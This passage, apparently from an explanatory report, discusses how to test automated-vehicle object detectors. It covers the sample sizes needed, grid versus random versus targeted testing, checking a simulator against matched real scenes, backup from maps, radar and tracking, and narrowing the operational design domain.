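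Even at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a vehicle that passes 100 stop signs a day would fail at one every ten days on average. The rule becomes impractical for rarer events. US roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven, so a manufacturer would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that its vehicles have a lower death rate.

### Grids, random samples and searches

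| Method | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | Results at every tested combination, and how factors interact | A failure rate on the road, or results between the tested levels |
| Random sample of real driving conditions | An upper limit on the failure rate in those conditions | Claims about combinations too rare to appear in the sample |
| Targeted search | Proof that particular failures exist | A failure rate, or proof that no failures remain |

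A test grid gives equal weight to a clear night and a foggy night with a half-hidden sign, although the clear night may be a thousand times more common. If 5 per cent of the runs fail, the failure rate on the road could be much higher or lower. To estimate it, the tester has to weight each result by how often that combination of conditions occurs on the road.

Random sampling applies these weights automatically, and it needs the same 3,000 encounters however many factors there are. But it can miss rare dangers. A combination that occurs in one encounter out of 10,000 has only a 26 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 3,000. Testers can include more fog than occurs on real roads and then give each foggy encounter less weight, but they still need to know how common fog is.

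A targeted search uses earlier results to choose the next test, for example by moving a van until detection fails. If it finds 40 failures in 1,000 runs, that doesn't imply a failure rate of 4 per cent, because the tests were chosen to produce failures. Some searches also rely on the doubtful assumption that a detector never recovers as the weather gets worse. Pettersen and Zhu test up to 40 strengths of simulated weather in order. Halving the remaining interval each time would instead take about six tests, but it relies on this assumption, and confidence partly recovered in their snow tests.

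The three methods work best in sequence. A search can find the failures worth fixing, a coarse grid can show which factors interact, and a new random sample can then measure the failure rate of the repaired system. Reusing the failures found by the search as the final test would likely underestimate that rate, because the system has already been repaired to handle them.

### Does the simulator fail where the road does?

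Most of these runs have to be done in a simulator, so the safety case needs evidence that detectors behave there as they do on real roads. Realistic images aren't enough, because the realism of synthetic fog poorly predicted how useful it was for training.

Testers can check a simulator directly by comparing real scenes with simulated copies. They drive towards a real object and record its distance, the visibility, the light level, the sun's position and the camera settings. They then rebuild the scene in the simulator and run the same detector on both versions. They mainly compare the distance at which the detector first makes a stable detection in each version, and whether it loses the object at the same points. They must reserve some scenes for this test and not use them to adjust the simulator.

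Suppose that in 30 matched scenes the simulated range is on average 4 metres too long, and the error has a standard deviation of 6 metres. If a new simulated scene gives a range of 30 metres, the best estimate of the real range is 26 metres. To get a range that the real vehicle should reach in about 95 per cent of cases, the tester subtracts about 10 metres more (1.65 × 6), which leaves 16. The speed limit on a dry road drops from 53 to 35 km/h. This calculation assumes that the errors are normally distributed, but 30 scenes are too few to confirm that for the extremes.

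A simulator must also match reality in how much each condition degrades detection, because it could be accurate in clear daylight and still greatly underestimate the effect of fog. The fog hall in Ingolstadt would suit this check for fog, but agreement there would be little evidence of accuracy for glare, moving pedestrians or distances beyond 50 metres.

The NIST study falls well short of this. Vassilev and colleagues set up the simulated camera to resemble the real one, but they call the validation from their two real drives qualitative. A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would have the UN rules require manufacturers to document each simulator's purpose and identify its limitations.

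### Counting on the rest of the vehicle

A vehicle may still stop when its detector misses an object. Vassilev and colleagues point out that perception is only one of several systems that determine whether a vehicle is safe. Tracking can bridge a short gap in detections, a stored map can contain a sign that the camera missed, and radar may detect a stopped car that the camera didn't. A safety case should count these other systems, but only for failures they have been shown to cover.

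Suppose a detector misses 1 in 1,000 stop signs, whether permanent or temporary, and the map includes all the permanent ones, which make up 98 per cent of the total. Using both, the vehicle misses only 1 sign in 50,000 overall, but it still misses 1 in 1,000 temporary signs. These include the signs near roadworks and school buses, where people are most likely to be on the road.

Tracking is similarly limited because it can only continue a track that has already started. It might have helped on the slower NIST road drive, but not on the faster one.

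### Fewer conditions, more sensors or more miles?

Fleet experience can expose detectors to conditions no tester would think of. But a fleet has to drive in fog to provide evidence about fog, which puts other road users at some risk. When a driver supervises the system, many failures end in a correction instead of a crash, and those corrections provide evidence only if someone records and examines them.

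Software updates also weaken the evidence from miles driven before them, because a retrained detector can miss objects that the old one found. At a UN meeting in October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI mainly through the manufacturer's own processes, so that each model update would not need a new approval. The manufacturer's checks for newly missed objects would then matter more.

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so they can provide evidence sooner. According to a European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, researchers tested near-miss indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and time to collision scored 0.832. But an automated vehicle that calculates these indicators from its own detections won't record a near miss with a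 pedestrian it never detected, so an independent sensor or a later review of the recordings has to supply the distance.

Adding sensors can reduce the failure rate sharply if the sensors fail independently. In that case, if a camera and a radar each miss 1 object in 100, both would miss the same object only once in 10,000 encounters. Supporting the 1-in-100 figure would take about 300 failure-free encounters for each sensor, whereas testing the combined figure directly would take about 30,000. Relying on the smaller tests isn't justified if the two sensors often miss the same objects, such as people behind vans. The small gains from radar in the FogDrive tests are another reason to measure the combination directly.

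Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) reduces the number of conditions that need evidence. The original UN rules for automated lane keeping, in a copy published by MarkLines, allowed it only up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Later amendments raised the speed limit. A narrower ODD makes the vehicle less useful, and the restriction works only if the vehicle detects when it is about to leave its ODD.

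On the present evidence, a narrow ODD is the best starting point, because neither extra sensors nor fleet mileage has yet produced a measured failure rate for fog, glare or occlusion. A manufacturer can then widen the ODD one condition at a time as test results come in. The limits can also vary with detection range. For example, a vehicle that may drive at 47 km/h when it can reliably detect obstacles at 25 metres could slow to 28 km/h when that range falls to 12 metres.

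Some conditions are easier to exclude than others. A vehicle can calculate the sun's position for any street and time, so it can avoid driving towards a low sun or slow down beforehand. It can avoid darkness by driving only during daylight. Fog can form partway through a journey, so the vehicle has to measure it while driving. A parked van can block the view on almost any town street in any weather, so the vehicle has to slow down wherever someone could step out from behind one.
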